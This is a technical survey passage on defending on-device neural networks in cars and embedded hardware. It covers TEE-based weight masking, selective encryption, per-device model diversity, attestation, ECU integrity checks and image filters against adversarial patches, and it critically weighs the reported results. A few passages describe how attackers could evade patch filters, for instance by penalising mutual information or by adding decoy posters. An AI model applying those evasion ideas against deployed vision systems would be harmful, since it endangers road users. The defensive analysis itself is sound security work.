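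### Amulet: two visits to the TEE

Amulet applies this algebra to a whole network. The TEE masks the weights once and moves them to ordinary memory. Each inference then needs two exchanges with the TEE, one to mask the input and one to unmask the output, however many layers the model has.

A thief could learn the masks by choosing special inputs. In the example, a thief who enters (1, 0) would get back (1, 1), the first row of A. To prevent this, Amulet subtracts a fresh random matrix from every input before masking it. After the first layer, the GPU adds a correction that the TEE has prepared.

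Activation functions are harder to mask than multiplications. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It can give the wrong answer when values are mixed by adding them together. For example, ReLU(3 − 5) is 0, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−5) is 3. The correct result can still be recovered if the numbers are shuffled, since ReLU treats each one separately, or multiplied by positive numbers.

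Before each ReLU, Amulet therefore swaps the mixing mask for a shuffle. It first expands each number into a small block of multiples to keep the real values hidden. It applies ReLU to the shuffled blocks, then shrinks them back and restores the mixing mask. This takes four extra matrix multiplications per ReLU, all on the GPU, while ordinary layers need almost no extra work.

Mao and colleagues tested 12 models, from AlexNet to the largest GPT-2. Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected model on the same GPU. For the models that fit entirely in the TEE, which did not include the language models, Amulet was 8 to 9 times as fast as running them there. Together these figures imply that the TEE alone took roughly 20 to 40 times as long as the GPU, not far from the factor of 50 in the original argument.

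Classifications did not change in any test. Rounding errors in the outputs were about 0.0001 for image models and reached 0.017 for the largest GPT-2. Mao and colleagues then added a normalisation step that made these errors negligible.

The test machine was a laptop with an Intel Core i7, SGX and an RTX 2070S graphics card, not embedded hardware. The Arm processors in the Jetson boards have no SGX. Mao and colleagues expect the design to work with other TEEs but did not test it on TrustZone. If the overhead carried over to the Xavier, the detector would take 42 to 72 ms per image, within the 100 ms limit. However, on a board whose slowest runs take 4.4 times the median, it would sometimes far exceed the limit.

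Three further costs do not appear in the slowdown:

- Masked models take more storage. ResNet-18 grows from 43 to 56 MB and ResNet-50 from 90 to 266 MB, mainly because of the extra matrices for the activation functions. A Jetson has room for this, but a microcontroller does not.
- The TEE has to prepare new random matrices for every inference. This takes 6 ms for ResNet-18 on tiny images and 0.7 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. Mao and colleagues suggest doing it while the device is idle, but a camera at 30 images a second would need 0.18 seconds of preparation in every second of driving.
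- Amulet has no equivalent of Slalom's check. An intruder who controls Linux cannot read the weights but can alter the masked model or its results, and the TEE will unmask whatever comes back.

The masked weights also reveal a little about the real ones, although Mao and colleagues conclude from their security proof that they carry no information. Multiplying every weight in W by ten would multiply every entry of A⁻¹WB by ten, and the masks come from a fixed range, so an observer learns something about the overall size of the weights. That is far too little to rebuild a model, but it means that the proof's assumptions do not exactly match the masks. Other cryptographers should therefore examine the scheme before a carmaker relies on it.

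Amulet makes the most sense on a device whose GPU cannot work inside the TEE. If the GPU can work there, as with FlexServe, the developer avoids most of this delay and does not need to disguise anything.

### Splitting filters and adding decoys

ConvShatter, the method in *MirageNet*, disguises convolutional networks by splitting each filter into a sum. For example, a filter with the weights (5, 2) can be written as (3, 2.5) + 0.5 × (4, −1), where (4, −1) is a shared filter and 0.5 is a secret coefficient. For the input (1, 1), the GPU applies (3, 2.5) and (4, −1) separately and gets 5.5 and 3. The TEE then computes 5.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 7, the same result as the original filter.

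The GPU also applies decoy filters whose results the TEE discards, and the order of filters and channels is secret. All the filters in a layer use the same few shared filters, which limits the extra arithmetic. But the TEE has to recombine the results after every disguised layer, so deeper networks need more crossings between the GPU and the TEE.

Zheng and colleagues report that AlexNet disguised with ConvShatter kept 69% to 73% of the speed of a plain combination of TEE and GPU, compared with 55% to 57% for GroupCover, an earlier disguise. On their measure of theft, GroupCover scored 1.14 and ConvShatter 0.56. But a thief could score 1 by ignoring the disguised weights and using queries alone, so the attack on ConvShatter was weaker than it should have been.

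The paper does not specify its hardware and has a placeholder where the final speed figure should be, so its results are best treated as preliminary.

A model can also be disguised without a TEE. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) criticizes TEE methods for tying a model to particular hardware, and instead makes the numbers that undo the disguise depend on a user's key. This helps a company that sells models for many kinds of device. It probably offers less protection against theft by a paying user, who has a valid key.

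### Encrypting a twentieth of the weights

Encrypting the weights protects them from a thief who reads a captured device's memory chips, but the processor must then decrypt them for every inference. *TT-SEAL* (Min, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) encrypts only the weights that matter most.

TT-SEAL works on models compressed by tensor-train decomposition, which replaces a large block of weights with a chain of small blocks, called cores, whose product approximates the original. This shrinks ResNet-18 to 1.8 million weights but makes partial encryption harder, because each remaining weight carries more information. An earlier method protected an ordinary ResNet-18 by encrypting half of its weights, but encrypting even 90% did not protect the compressed version.

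The developer selects the cores in three steps before release:

1. Score each core by how strongly small changes to it affect the model's loss and outputs.
2. Encrypt more and more cores until a thief's copy is at most three percentage points more accurate than it would be with everything encrypted. The total score at that point becomes the threshold.
3. Find the set of cores that reaches the threshold with the fewest weights.

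TT-SEAL encrypted 4.9% of the weights in ResNet-18, 6.5% in VGG-16 and 15.9% in MobileNetV2, in addition to the first and last layers. Decryption took 58% of ResNet-18's inference time with full encryption, for a total of 2.4λ, and 2.8% with TT-SEAL, for a total of 1.03λ.

These figures come from a prototype with a single processor core at 100 MHz. The faster Orange Pi from the TZ-LLM tests could decrypt all of the compressed ResNet-18 in less than a millisecond, so selective encryption is mainly useful for cheap, slow chips.

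Min and colleagues also measured how secrecy affects adversarial examples, which few studies of model theft do. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on AI that runs on the device. Half of the defences in those papers address model theft and none address adversarial inputs, although about a third of the attack papers cover such inputs.

In the TT-SEAL tests, the attacker built a substitute model from whatever weights were readable, added faint noise to images to fool it, and then gave those images to the real model. The table shows how often ResNet-18 misclassified them.

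| Limit on the noise | Inner layers readable | TT-SEAL | Everything encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 4 colour steps | 87.2% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 8 colour steps | 98.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| 16 colour steps | 100.0% | 34.9% | 34.8% |

This is good evidence that secret weights make attacks much harder to design, at least for an attacker with 5,000 training images and no better substitute. MobileNetV2 gave similar results. VGG-16 misclassified only 15% of images at 8 steps even with its inner layers readable, so its results show little about the effect of encryption.

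The attacker in these tests replaced the encrypted weights with random numbers before training the substitute. An attacker with a similar public model could start from better values, and encrypting only 5%, which was enough here, might then be too little. TT-SEAL also has no TEE to protect the weights after decryption, so an attacker who controls the device's software may be able to read them all.

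### What each method hides

The delays in the table come from different machines, and each λ is the time the unprotected model takes on the machine used for that delay. The range for TEESlice is a rough estimate based on Amulet's speed and the finding that Amulet is 1.5 to 3 times faster than earlier partitioning methods.

| System | What stays secret | What leaks | Delay | Accelerator use | Hardware tested |
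|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ, last layer inside | The last layer and who was in the training data | All other layers | 1.03λ on the main processor | None in the tests | HiKey 960 board |
| Slalom | The user's input | All weights | 14λ for ResNet-18 | Matrix multiplications | Intel processor with SGX, and a GPU |
| TEESlice | The private slices | The public model | About 4–14λ | The public model | Laptop with SGX and RTX 2070S |
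| Amulet | The values of the weights | The model's structure and the rough size of its weights | 2.8–4.8λ | The whole masked model | Laptop with SGX and RTX 2070S |
| ConvShatter | How the filter parts fit together | The parts themselves, mixed with decoys | About 1.4 times a plain TEE–GPU system | Convolutions | Not stated |
| TT-SEAL | 5–16% of the weights, plus the first and last layers | The remaining weights | 1.03–1.07λ | Matrix unit on the chip | 100 MHz prototype processor |

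## Hidden models, signed updates and attestation

In the TT-SEAL tests, keeping a model's weights secret made it much harder to fool, at least for an attacker with little data and no good substitute model. Other tests of secrecy as a defence have given mixed results.

### Does secrecy stop adversarial examples?

Wilson and colleagues attacked DeiT-Base, a larger relative of the vision transformer they ran inside TrustZone. An attack with access to the weights succeeded on 99.4% of images, and one without access succeeded on 60%, so hiding the weights was still a poor defence. These were different published attacks, so part of the gap may come from the methods rather than the secrecy. The black-box attack uses only the model's final label and improves its image query by query, so its success also depends on the number of queries, which is missing from the comparison.

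Secrecy protected much better against bit-flip attacks, which change a few stored bits of the weights, because the attacker has to know which of the millions of bits matter. In the same comparison, this attack always succeeded when the attacker knew the weights and never otherwise.

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) describes Pelta, a defence for federated learning, where any participant can search the shared model for weaknesses. To work out how to change an image's pixels, an attacker multiplies the gradients of all the layers, from the output back to the image. Pelta hides only the first layers' weights, outputs and gradients in the TEE, so the attacker lacks the last factor in the product.

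Suppose the first layer multiplies a pixel by −2, and the loss rises by 3 for each unit increase in the layer's output. The gradient for the pixel is −2 × 3 = −6, so an attacker raises the loss by darkening the pixel. An attacker who sees only the 3 doesn't know whether to darken or brighten it.

Queyrut and colleagues calculate that hiding this much takes 15.2 MB of memory for a large vision transformer (1.3% of the model) and 65 KB for a large convolutional network. They simulated the shield by withholding the hidden values from the attacker, then attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that each model had classified correctly. The table gives robust accuracy. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

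| Model | PGD, no shield | PGD, Pelta | Auto-PGD, no shield | Auto-PGD, Pelta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 57.3% |

These figures are suspiciously high. None of the models had adversarial training, yet all scored higher than the adversarially trained WideResNet's 54%. The likely explanation is gradient masking, as with quantised networks. The attack replaced the hidden layers with a randomly initialised enlarging step, which is a crude guess at those layers.

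A more capable attacker would train a substitute for the hidden layers. Queyrut and colleagues argue that the attacker has little time to do this before the next version of the model arrives and knows nothing about the first layers. The second point doesn't hold if the developer started from a public model, because the attacker can copy its first layers. They also acknowledge that Pelta does nothing against black-box attacks. Pelta uses few resources and makes attacks harder, but a developer should not use it in place of adversarial training.

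They also tested a pair of models, from which the device picks one at random for each image. Robust accuracy against an attack designed for such pairs was 98.8% when both models were shielded, but 46% to 50% when only one was, because the attack still fooled the unshielded model most of the time.

### One captured car, a million identical models

When every car in a fleet runs the same weights, an adversarial image that fools the detector in one captured car also fools the detectors in all the others. The attacker therefore doesn't need adversarial examples that transfer between different models.

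Two papers from October 2026, by overlapping teams, propose giving each device a slightly different model to prevent this. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeilNN, which changes both the structure and the weights of each copy. It adds groups of neurons whose effects cancel out, such as two identical neurons that feed the next layer with weights of 0.7 and −0.7. It also splits, merges and inserts layers. These changes don't affect the model's answers, so VeilNN then adds random noise to the weights to make the answers change too.

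*Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes BMO, which changes only the weights. It treats each row of a weight matrix as a vector, adds noise to its direction and keeps its length. For example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). If noise changes the direction to (0.7, 0.8), BMO rescales the row to length 5, which gives about (3.29, 3.76). The server does this once per copy, without retraining.

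| | VeilNN | BMO |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that failed on other devices, at the recommended noise | 49% | 61% |
| Average loss of clean accuracy | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| What counts as a successful attack | Any wrong label | Only the wrong label the attacker chose |
| Success rate if the original model leaks | 80% | At least 54% |

BMO's advantage comes partly from how it scores attacks. If an attacker wants a stop sign to look like a speed-limit sign and the car classifies it as a billboard, BMO counts the attack as a failure, even though the car still doesn't stop. Its headline figure of 69% also averages over noise levels above the recommended range. At full strength, clean accuracy fell by up to 6.6%.

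The scores measure how well attacks transfer, not how robust the models are. Both papers report a score of 0% for adversarial training, although an adversarially trained model normally resists about half of white-box attacks on CIFAR-10. The papers probably count only images that already fooled the captured device, which always fool an identical copy.

Both methods depend on keeping the original model secret, and a thief may be able to reconstruct it. If each copy is the original plus independent noise, averaging the weights of 25 captured copies reduces the noise to about a fifth of its level in one copy. VeilNN's structural changes make the copies harder to line up for averaging, but BMO lacks this protection.

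A million different models would also be impossible to test, and twenty versions would give almost the same protection. If each version ran in 5% of the fleet, an image that fooled one captured car would fool all the cars with the same version and, at VeilNN's transfer rate, 45.5% of the rest. That is about 48% of the fleet, compared with 45.5% if every car had a different model.

The carmaker in the earlier example would then need 7,680 accuracy tests a year instead of 384. Computing the attacks would take 3.5 card-hours per test and cost about $27,000 in total, but at an hour per test on the track, one crew would need about four years to run a year's tests. The carmaker would therefore have to do most of the testing in simulation.

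With only 20 versions, the carmaker could train 20 separate detectors. In the VeilNN experiments, ordinary retraining stopped 30% to 44% of attacks from transferring, depending on their strength, compared with 35% to 57% for VeilNN. Twenty PBCAT runs for each of eight releases would cost about $56,000 a year, and each detector would have some robustness of its own. Oesch and colleagues consider such individual robustness essential, because a different model on another device doesn't help the device that the attacker has captured. They also consider the value of diversity across a fleet unproven and want researchers to report how it declines as the attacker captures more devices. An attacker with all 20 versions could search for one patch that fools them all.

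### Keys, boot and updates

Attackers often get in by much simpler means. In 2021, intruders gained access to 150,000 live Verkada customer cameras, some of which ran AI on board. According to Oesch and colleagues, the company had neglected basic measures such as unique, complex passwords and encryption of customer data.

Several basic protections fit on very small chips because they run no neural network. They need some protected storage, a few cryptographic routines and a counter. A typical device uses them like this:

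1. **Key storage.** The factory gives each device its own private key, in storage that ordinary software cannot read. It also installs the manufacturer's public key, which can check the manufacturer's signatures but not create them.
2. **Secure boot.** Code that nobody can alter checks the signature on the first program. That program checks the next one, and so on until the main software runs.
3. **Signed updates.** The device installs an update only if the signature is valid and the version number is not lower than the one in its protected counter. Without the counter, an attacker could install an old, genuinely signed version with a known security hole.
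4. **Attestation.** A server sends the device a random number. The TEE computes a fingerprint of the software, signs it together with the random number and sends it back. If the fingerprint is on the approved list, the server releases the key to the encrypted model.

The random number stops an intruder from replaying an old report. The TEE has to take the fingerprint itself, since a compromised program could report the approved one. Oesch and colleagues recommend that the approved list cover the model, the accelerator's settings and the code that prepares the images, because an intruder who controls the settings or the code can spoil the results without changing the weights.

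They also want each device to have its own credentials and no device to be able to sign updates for the others. With this design, a thief who extracts one camera's key can impersonate that camera but not the rest of the fleet. The server can stop sending models to that camera, but it cannot take back weights the thief has already copied.

### Brake controllers that must start in a tenth of a second

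A car contains dozens of electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that run functions such as braking and steering. An ECU typically has to start within 50 to 100 ms, and checking a signature over all of its firmware generally takes too long. Dafoe, Chen and Chen (2026), in *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs*, therefore let the unit start first and check random samples of its firmware while it runs. Their system, DACER, also repairs what it finds:

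1. The TEE in each ECU regularly checks random blocks of the stored firmware.
2. If a check fails, the controller inside the storage chip restores the last good version.
3. At fixed intervals, the ECUs in a group use a shared key to work out which of them must answer a challenge and what secret number it has to send. Its TEE releases the number only if every check since the last restart has succeeded.
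4. If the number is wrong or missing, the other ECUs alert the car's main controller.
5. The main controller waits for a safe moment and restarts the ECU, which removes the malware from its working memory.

The last step needs the main controller because an ECU cannot determine whether restarting is safe. For example, restarting a brake controller to repair it while the vehicle is on a motorway could cause an accident.

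A check that samples n blocks detects malware with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the share of blocks the malware altered. If the malware altered 1% of the blocks and each check samples 50, one check detects it 39% of the time and ten checks detect it 99% of the time. The malware can run until a check detects it, so the interval between checks matters more than how long each check takes.

On Raspberry Pi computers used in place of ECUs, producing and checking the evidence for 200 KiB of firmware took 72 ms. The three-step exchange between units took 30 ms of computation in total, and restoring the old firmware took 1.3 seconds. Preparing a 400 KiB image for sampling took 5.7 seconds, but this happens only once, on a more powerful computer in the car. Real ECUs are usually slower than a Raspberry Pi, so their checks would take longer.

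DACER looks only for malware in permanent storage, so it would miss an attack that exists only in working memory. The shared key is another weak point, because an attacker who extracts it from one unit's TEE could answer challenges for the whole group. Dafoe and colleagues assume that TrustZone prevents such extraction. They also do not settle how the main controller should decide when a restart is safe.

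### Checking a controller from inside TrustZone

An intruder who takes over a controller's working memory can change its behaviour without altering the stored firmware. Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025), in *CyFence*, address this by checking what the controller does. Their example is an anti-lock braking system, which keeps the wheels close to a target level of slip. Slip is 0 when a wheel rolls freely and 1 when it locks. The controller is a conventional formula and not a neural network, so engineers can calculate in advance how quickly the slip should approach its target:

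limits at time t = target ± e^(−ωξt)

Here ω describes how fast the system reacts and ξ how strongly it damps oscillations. The secure world stores these values and checks every result against the limits, which narrow over time. If the slip goes outside these limits, a backup controller takes over. The main controller stays in the normal world, so its manufacturer can update it without changing the trusted code.

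The check took 502 microseconds on a microcontroller, or 27 when the program looked up the exponential in a table instead of calculating it. The braking loop repeats every 5 ms, so the check uses 10% or 0.5% of each cycle. Longari and colleagues call both negligible, but 10% could be too much for a controller that is already busy.

In a simulation, a car braked from 126 to 18 km/h in 62.9 metres. When an attacker raised the target slip from 0.12 to 0.9, which nearly locks the wheels, the car needed 90.7 metres. With CyFence, which detected the attack after 0.18 seconds, the braking distance was 63.9 metres. The slowest detection took 0.88 seconds, for an attack that lengthened the braking distance by only 0.8 metres without CyFence.

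CyFence relies on trustworthy sensor data and a formula for correct behaviour. No such formula exists for an object detector, because nobody can calculate in advance which objects should appear in the next image. A carmaker could still apply a similar check to the steering and braking commands based on the detections, for instance to reject a turn that is unsafe at the current speed.

### Proving that a model ran

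A remote operator may want proof that a sensor's answer came from the right model and not from malware. The obvious solution is to run the model in the secure world, but then all the inference software joins the trusted computing base. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, keep that software out of the secure world on a microcontroller with 64 KB of secure memory and 192 KB of ordinary memory. Each inference works as follows:

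1. The secure world checks that the request comes from an authorised user who has not exceeded an agreed number of inferences.
2. It switches off interrupts, so that no other program can run.
3. It unlocks the memory that holds the model and the inference code, and starts the code in the normal world.
4. The code reads the sensor directly and runs the model.
5. The secure world locks the memory again and signs a record of the code, the model and the answer.

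The processor has only one core, so with interrupts off, nothing else can read the model while it is unlocked. A bug in the inference code can still corrupt the result, but it cannot compromise the keys in the secure world. VECODI needs 1,523 lines of trusted code instead of 34,865.

With a small image classifier, the whole process took 1,161.76 ms, 0.83 ms more than a comparison version without the special memory protection. Neither time includes signing the answer, which takes another 230 ms, so a complete inference with proof takes about 1,390 ms. Both versions also check who sent each request. A similar check elsewhere in the system took 457 ms, so the classifier alone may need only about 700 ms, about half as long as a complete inference with proof.

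That is acceptable for a sensor that reports once a minute. However, by the same estimate, interrupts are off for about 0.7 seconds, and the device cannot react to anything else during that time. VECODI would therefore not suit a microcontroller that also controls a motor.

In the tests, only the last three layers were secret, which leaves the model open to the attacks on partial shielding. The developer can instead encrypt the whole 76 KB model. Based on the measured times for smaller parts, decrypting it and setting it up would take about 140 ms, once per session.

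The limit on inferences also helps against black-box attackers, who usually need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. It works for a medical sensor that answers on request, but no useful limit is possible for a car's camera, which has to process 30 images a second and so reaches 1,000 in 33 seconds.

### What still gets through

If an adversarial patch on a stop sign makes the model misread it, VECODI will still produce a valid proof, because the right code ran the right model on a genuine camera image. Secure boot and attestation would not detect the attack either, since the software is unchanged.

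A signature also shows only who approved a model, not whether the model works properly. If a developer ships an adversarially trained model that has suffered catastrophic overfitting, or one with a backdoor planted before release, every car will accept it. Oesch and colleagues suggest sending devices occasional test images with known answers. This can reveal a model with widespread errors, but a backdoor reacts only to its trigger, which the test images are unlikely to contain.

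Physical attacks can break the TEE on which everything else depends. Kiri and colleagues exclude them, as do most designs for TrustZone. A thief can measure a stolen device's power use during inference to work out the weights, or disturb its power supply to make the chip skip a security check. One countermeasure, masking, splits each secret number into random parts, so that 5 might become 37 and −32. In one set of chip designs, masking multiplied the product of chip area and delay by about five. Processing the numbers in random order adds less overhead, but researchers have recovered the order from power measurements.

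Some chips erase their keys when they detect tampering, so an attacker who can trigger the detection can disable the device. Oesch and colleagues give the example of a heart monitor disabled at a critical moment. A manufacturer therefore has to decide in advance what a drone or monitor may keep doing when it fails a check or cannot reach the server.

### What the rules for vehicles require

UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, and to show that it has assessed and treated the risks to each vehicle type before that type can be approved. An annex lists threats and matching measures, such as checking that messages are authentic and protecting cryptographic keys. UN Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates. The carmaker has to protect updates against tampering, keep track of which software each vehicle type has, and make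 sure that a failed update leaves the vehicle in a safe state. The engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how to analyse and manage threats from the first design to the end of a vehicle's life, but it prescribes no particular technology. None of the three requires adversarial training or a TEE, although Regulation 155 mentions hardware security modules (separate chips or protected units for keys) as an example of safe key storage. A carmaker that identifies adversarial patches as a serious risk therefore has to address that risk, but it can choose the defence.

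## Filtering camera images before the model sees them

A carmaker may be unable to retrain its detector against adversarial patches, for example because a supplier delivered it as a closed program. The carmaker can instead add a filter that cleans each camera image before the detector processes it. The detector stays the same, so a software update can add the filter to cars already on the road. Unlike adversarial training, though, a filter takes extra time and energy for every image.

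### What the filters look for

JPEG compression, the usual format for photographs, removes fine detail as a side effect. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the weakest patterns to zero. This can erase faint noise, but not a patch with strong colours.

Many adversarial patches look like colourful static, so local gradient smoothing (LGS) measures how sharply the pixels change from one to the next and tones down the areas with the sharpest changes. Leaves, gravel and lettering also have sharp changes, so LGS damages parts of the image that the detector needs.

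Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of pixels with a given value, and the sum runs over all values. A plain grey area has an entropy of 0 bits, and an area with four equally common shades has 2 bits. Jedi maps the entropy, uses a small network to complete the outline of the suspicious area, and then paints over that area, according to *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025).

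Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a network to mark pixels that appear to belong to an adversarial patch, then extends the marked area to a full patch shape and removes it. The object detector needs no retraining, but SAC's network may need it when attackers invent a new kind of patch.

Wu and colleagues, who propose the randomised detector, compared these four filters and ObjectSeeker, which runs the detector on many partly covered copies of each image. The table gives some of the attack success rates they reported. Clean accuracy is measured as mAP50, and the times include running the detector. The table lists no time for Jedi because only a MATLAB version was available.

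| Filter | Time | Clean accuracy | Stop sign | Stop sign, smooth patch | Person, square patch | Traffic light, wide patch | Car, fixed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1λ | 56.2% | 72.8% | 37.5% | 58.7% | 72.9% | 91.3% |
| JPEG | 6.7λ | 53.7% | 75.1% | 36.0% | 56.7% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| LGS | 1.1λ | 47.2% | 52.1% | 41.4% | 29.8% | 35.1% | 64.8% |
| SAC | 5.6λ | 55.8% | 72.8% | 37.5% | 12.4% | 13.1% | 64.4% |
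| Jedi | – | – | 65.5% | 48.3% | 33.2% | 54.7% | 88.2% |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6λ | 55.7% | 65.1% | 28.7% | 33.6% | 51.2% | 91.3% |

JPEG compression made almost no difference. LGS weakened most attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy by nine points and made the smooth patch more effective than it was without a filter. Jedi also made the smooth patch more effective. SAC worked very well against square, noisy patches on people and traffic lights, but on stop signs every attack succeeded exactly as often as before. ObjectSeeker worked poorly against patches on the object itself, probably because covering the patch also covers part of the object.

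On the Jetson AGX Xavier, where 6.7λ fits within 100 ms, JPEG uses all of that time because the compression runs on the main processor. SAC takes 84 ms, so a run slightly slower than usual would miss the deadline. ObjectSeeker takes 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels 16 metres. If the slowest runs took 4.4 times the median, as in the worst series on the Orin NX, only LGS would still meet the deadline.

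A filter's speed also depends on how well it is programmed. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a benchmark of 11 defences, reports the reverse order, with SAC the fastest at 44 ms per image, LGS at 832 ms and Jedi at 3.4 seconds. NutNet, which uses a generative network to find areas that differ from ordinary images, gave the best protection. Averaged over 11 detectors, it raised the average precision for people with patches from 31% to 77%. It took 71 ms per image, though an embedded board would probably need longer.

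### PatchBlock step by step

Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed PatchBlock for boards like the Jetson. It runs on the main processor while the GPU runs the model, and it treats each image as follows:

1. Move a window of 50 by 50 pixels across the image and copy out a chunk at each stop.
2. Calculate how much the pixels in each chunk reveal about the pixels in the neighbouring chunks.
3. Use an isolation forest, a method for finding outliers, to pick the most unusual chunks.
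4. Simplify those chunks with singular value decomposition and put them back into the image.

The quantity in step 2 is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is how often value x in the chunk occurs together with value y in its neighbours, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs overall. Suppose every pixel is either dark or light, equally often. The mutual information is then 1 bit if a pixel in one chunk always matches its partner in the next, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found abnormally high mutual information wherever there was a patch. Comparing each chunk only with its neighbours, instead of with the whole image, cut the time for this step from about 250 to 60 ms on a laptop.

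An isolation forest consists of many decision trees, each built from a sample of the chunks. A tree keeps splitting its chunks into two groups until each chunk is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. Unusual chunks end up alone early. With scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 20, for example, a single cut at 10 isolates the 20, but isolating the 4 takes two cuts. Ordinary isolation forests cut at random, while PatchBlock chooses cuts to produce two compact groups with very different averages, so it needs fewer cuts.

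PatchBlock's recommended setting treats 1% of the chunks as suspicious. (Read literally, the published algorithm would select the other 99%, which is presumably a mistake.) Assuming the window moves 10 pixels at a time, a 224 by 224 image has 18 × 18 = 324 chunks, and it would change about three of them.

Singular value decomposition writes a chunk as a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight. PatchBlock keeps just enough of the strongest patterns to account for 85% to 90% of the information in the chunk. If the weights are 17, 2 and 1, the first pattern alone accounts for 85%, and the filter can drop the other two. The chunk keeps its broad colours but loses the fine structure that misleads the model.

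On a Jetson Orin, a printed-style patch cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 79.6% to 3%, and PatchBlock restored it to 67.95%. PatchBlock also raised a vision transformer's accuracy from almost zero to 78.1%. On ResNet-50, LGS reached 53.9% and an earlier method that used only dimensionality reduction reached 66.2%, so PatchBlock's search for outliers adds about two points to the simpler method.

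The results for person detection look even better but are weaker evidence. PatchBlock raised average precision on one data set from 14.28% to 92.86%. These percentages match 2/14 and 13/14, so the test may have been very small. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also describe the loss of accuracy on unpatched images as minimal but don't list it separately. That loss matters because almost all images from a car's camera are unpatched.

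### Real time for a gate, not for a car

Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider PatchBlock fast enough for real-time use. Their own measurements support this only for slow tasks.

| Step | Jetson Orin | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| PatchBlock before ResNet-50 | 0.20 s | 0.32 s |
| ResNet-50 itself | 0.06 s | 0.07 s |
| PatchBlock before person detection | 0.78 s | 1.38 s |

With ResNet-50 on the Orin, the filter and the model together take 4.3λ, but only 1.6λ fits within 100 ms. The Xavier's limit is 6.7λ because λ is a quarter as long there. Person detection is far too slow for driving on either board, since a car at 40 km/h travels nearly nine metres in 0.78 seconds.

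Their answer is to filter two to four images at once, to keep both the main processor and the GPU in use. This raises throughput but cannot shorten the delay. If four images together took 0.78 seconds, the same as one image alone, the Orin would handle five images a second instead of 1.3, but each answer would still arrive at least 0.78 seconds after its image. The first image in each batch would wait about 0.1 seconds longer, because a camera recording 30 images a second needs that long to deliver the other three.

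A camera that counts visitors at a gate every two seconds could run PatchBlock on either board. In a car, the filter would compete for the main processor's cores with other work, such as planning the route around obstacles.

PatchBlock uses less energy than two other filters, Jedi and ODDR. ODDR comes from the same group as PatchBlock and, like PatchBlock, finds outliers and reduces their detail.

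| Filter | Time per image | Energy per batch |
|---|---|---|
| PatchBlock | 0.317 s | 15.8 J |
| ODDR | 0.431 s | 20.6 J |
| Jedi | 1.133 s | 48.9 J |

The energy figures come from sensors in a Lambda Tensorbook, a laptop with a powerful graphics card, not from a Jetson. However, the 0.317-second time matches PatchBlock's classification time on the Orin Nano. The ranking may well be the same on a Jetson, but the energy figures do not apply to it. An Orin Nano set to 15 W would use at most 4.8 J in 0.317 seconds. At one image a second, a 50 watt-hour battery could supply that for about ten hours if it powered nothing else.

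### Attackers who know the filter

In their comparison, Wu and colleagues optimised the patches against the unfiltered detector. An adaptive attacker would optimise them against the filter and detector together. If the filter has a step without a useful gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG, the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they test PatchBlock only with published patches designed without it in mind. An attacker might get round it in two ways that nobody has reported trying. One is to penalise high mutual information while searching for a patch. The other is to hang a poster near the patch that looks even more unusual. If the filter always picks the most unusual 1% of chunks, the poster could use up that share and leave the patch untouched.

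The benchmark of 11 defences did include adaptive attacks. SAC was easy to bypass, and attackers could defeat LGS by optimising the patch for smoothness as well. Jedi held up better because lowering a patch's entropy to evade it also weakens the patch. Wu and colleagues' smooth patch got past Jedi more often than it fooled the unfiltered detector, but it fooled that detector only 48% of the time, compared with 66% for the noisy version. PAD, another filter, resisted adaptive attacks because it relies on a large, complex segmentation model, which also makes it take about 30 seconds per image.

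Patches that look like a dog or a cartoon present a similar trade-off. SAC did nothing against one such patch, but the patch was also a weaker attack. Without a filter, average precision was 73% against it, compared with 34% against a conventional noisy patch. The benchmark attributes the failure to the filters' narrow training, and retraining SAC raised average precision against one unfamiliar type of patch from 4% to 71%.

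Li and colleagues, whose PBCAT method trains detectors on patches and noise together, also warn that strong adaptive attacks can defeat LGS, SAC and Jedi. In the study of adversarial clothes, a single outfit breaks several defences in the physical world.

Researchers on driving systems have been slow to test defences against adaptive attacks. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 53 papers, of which 48 presented new attacks and only 8 presented defences. Three of those eight tested their defence against some form of adaptive attack, and one of the three only applied existing attacks to the new defence. Only one of the eight removed the attack from the camera image, as a filter does. Shen and colleagues could not determine from that paper how much delay the method adds or whether it withstands adaptive attacks.

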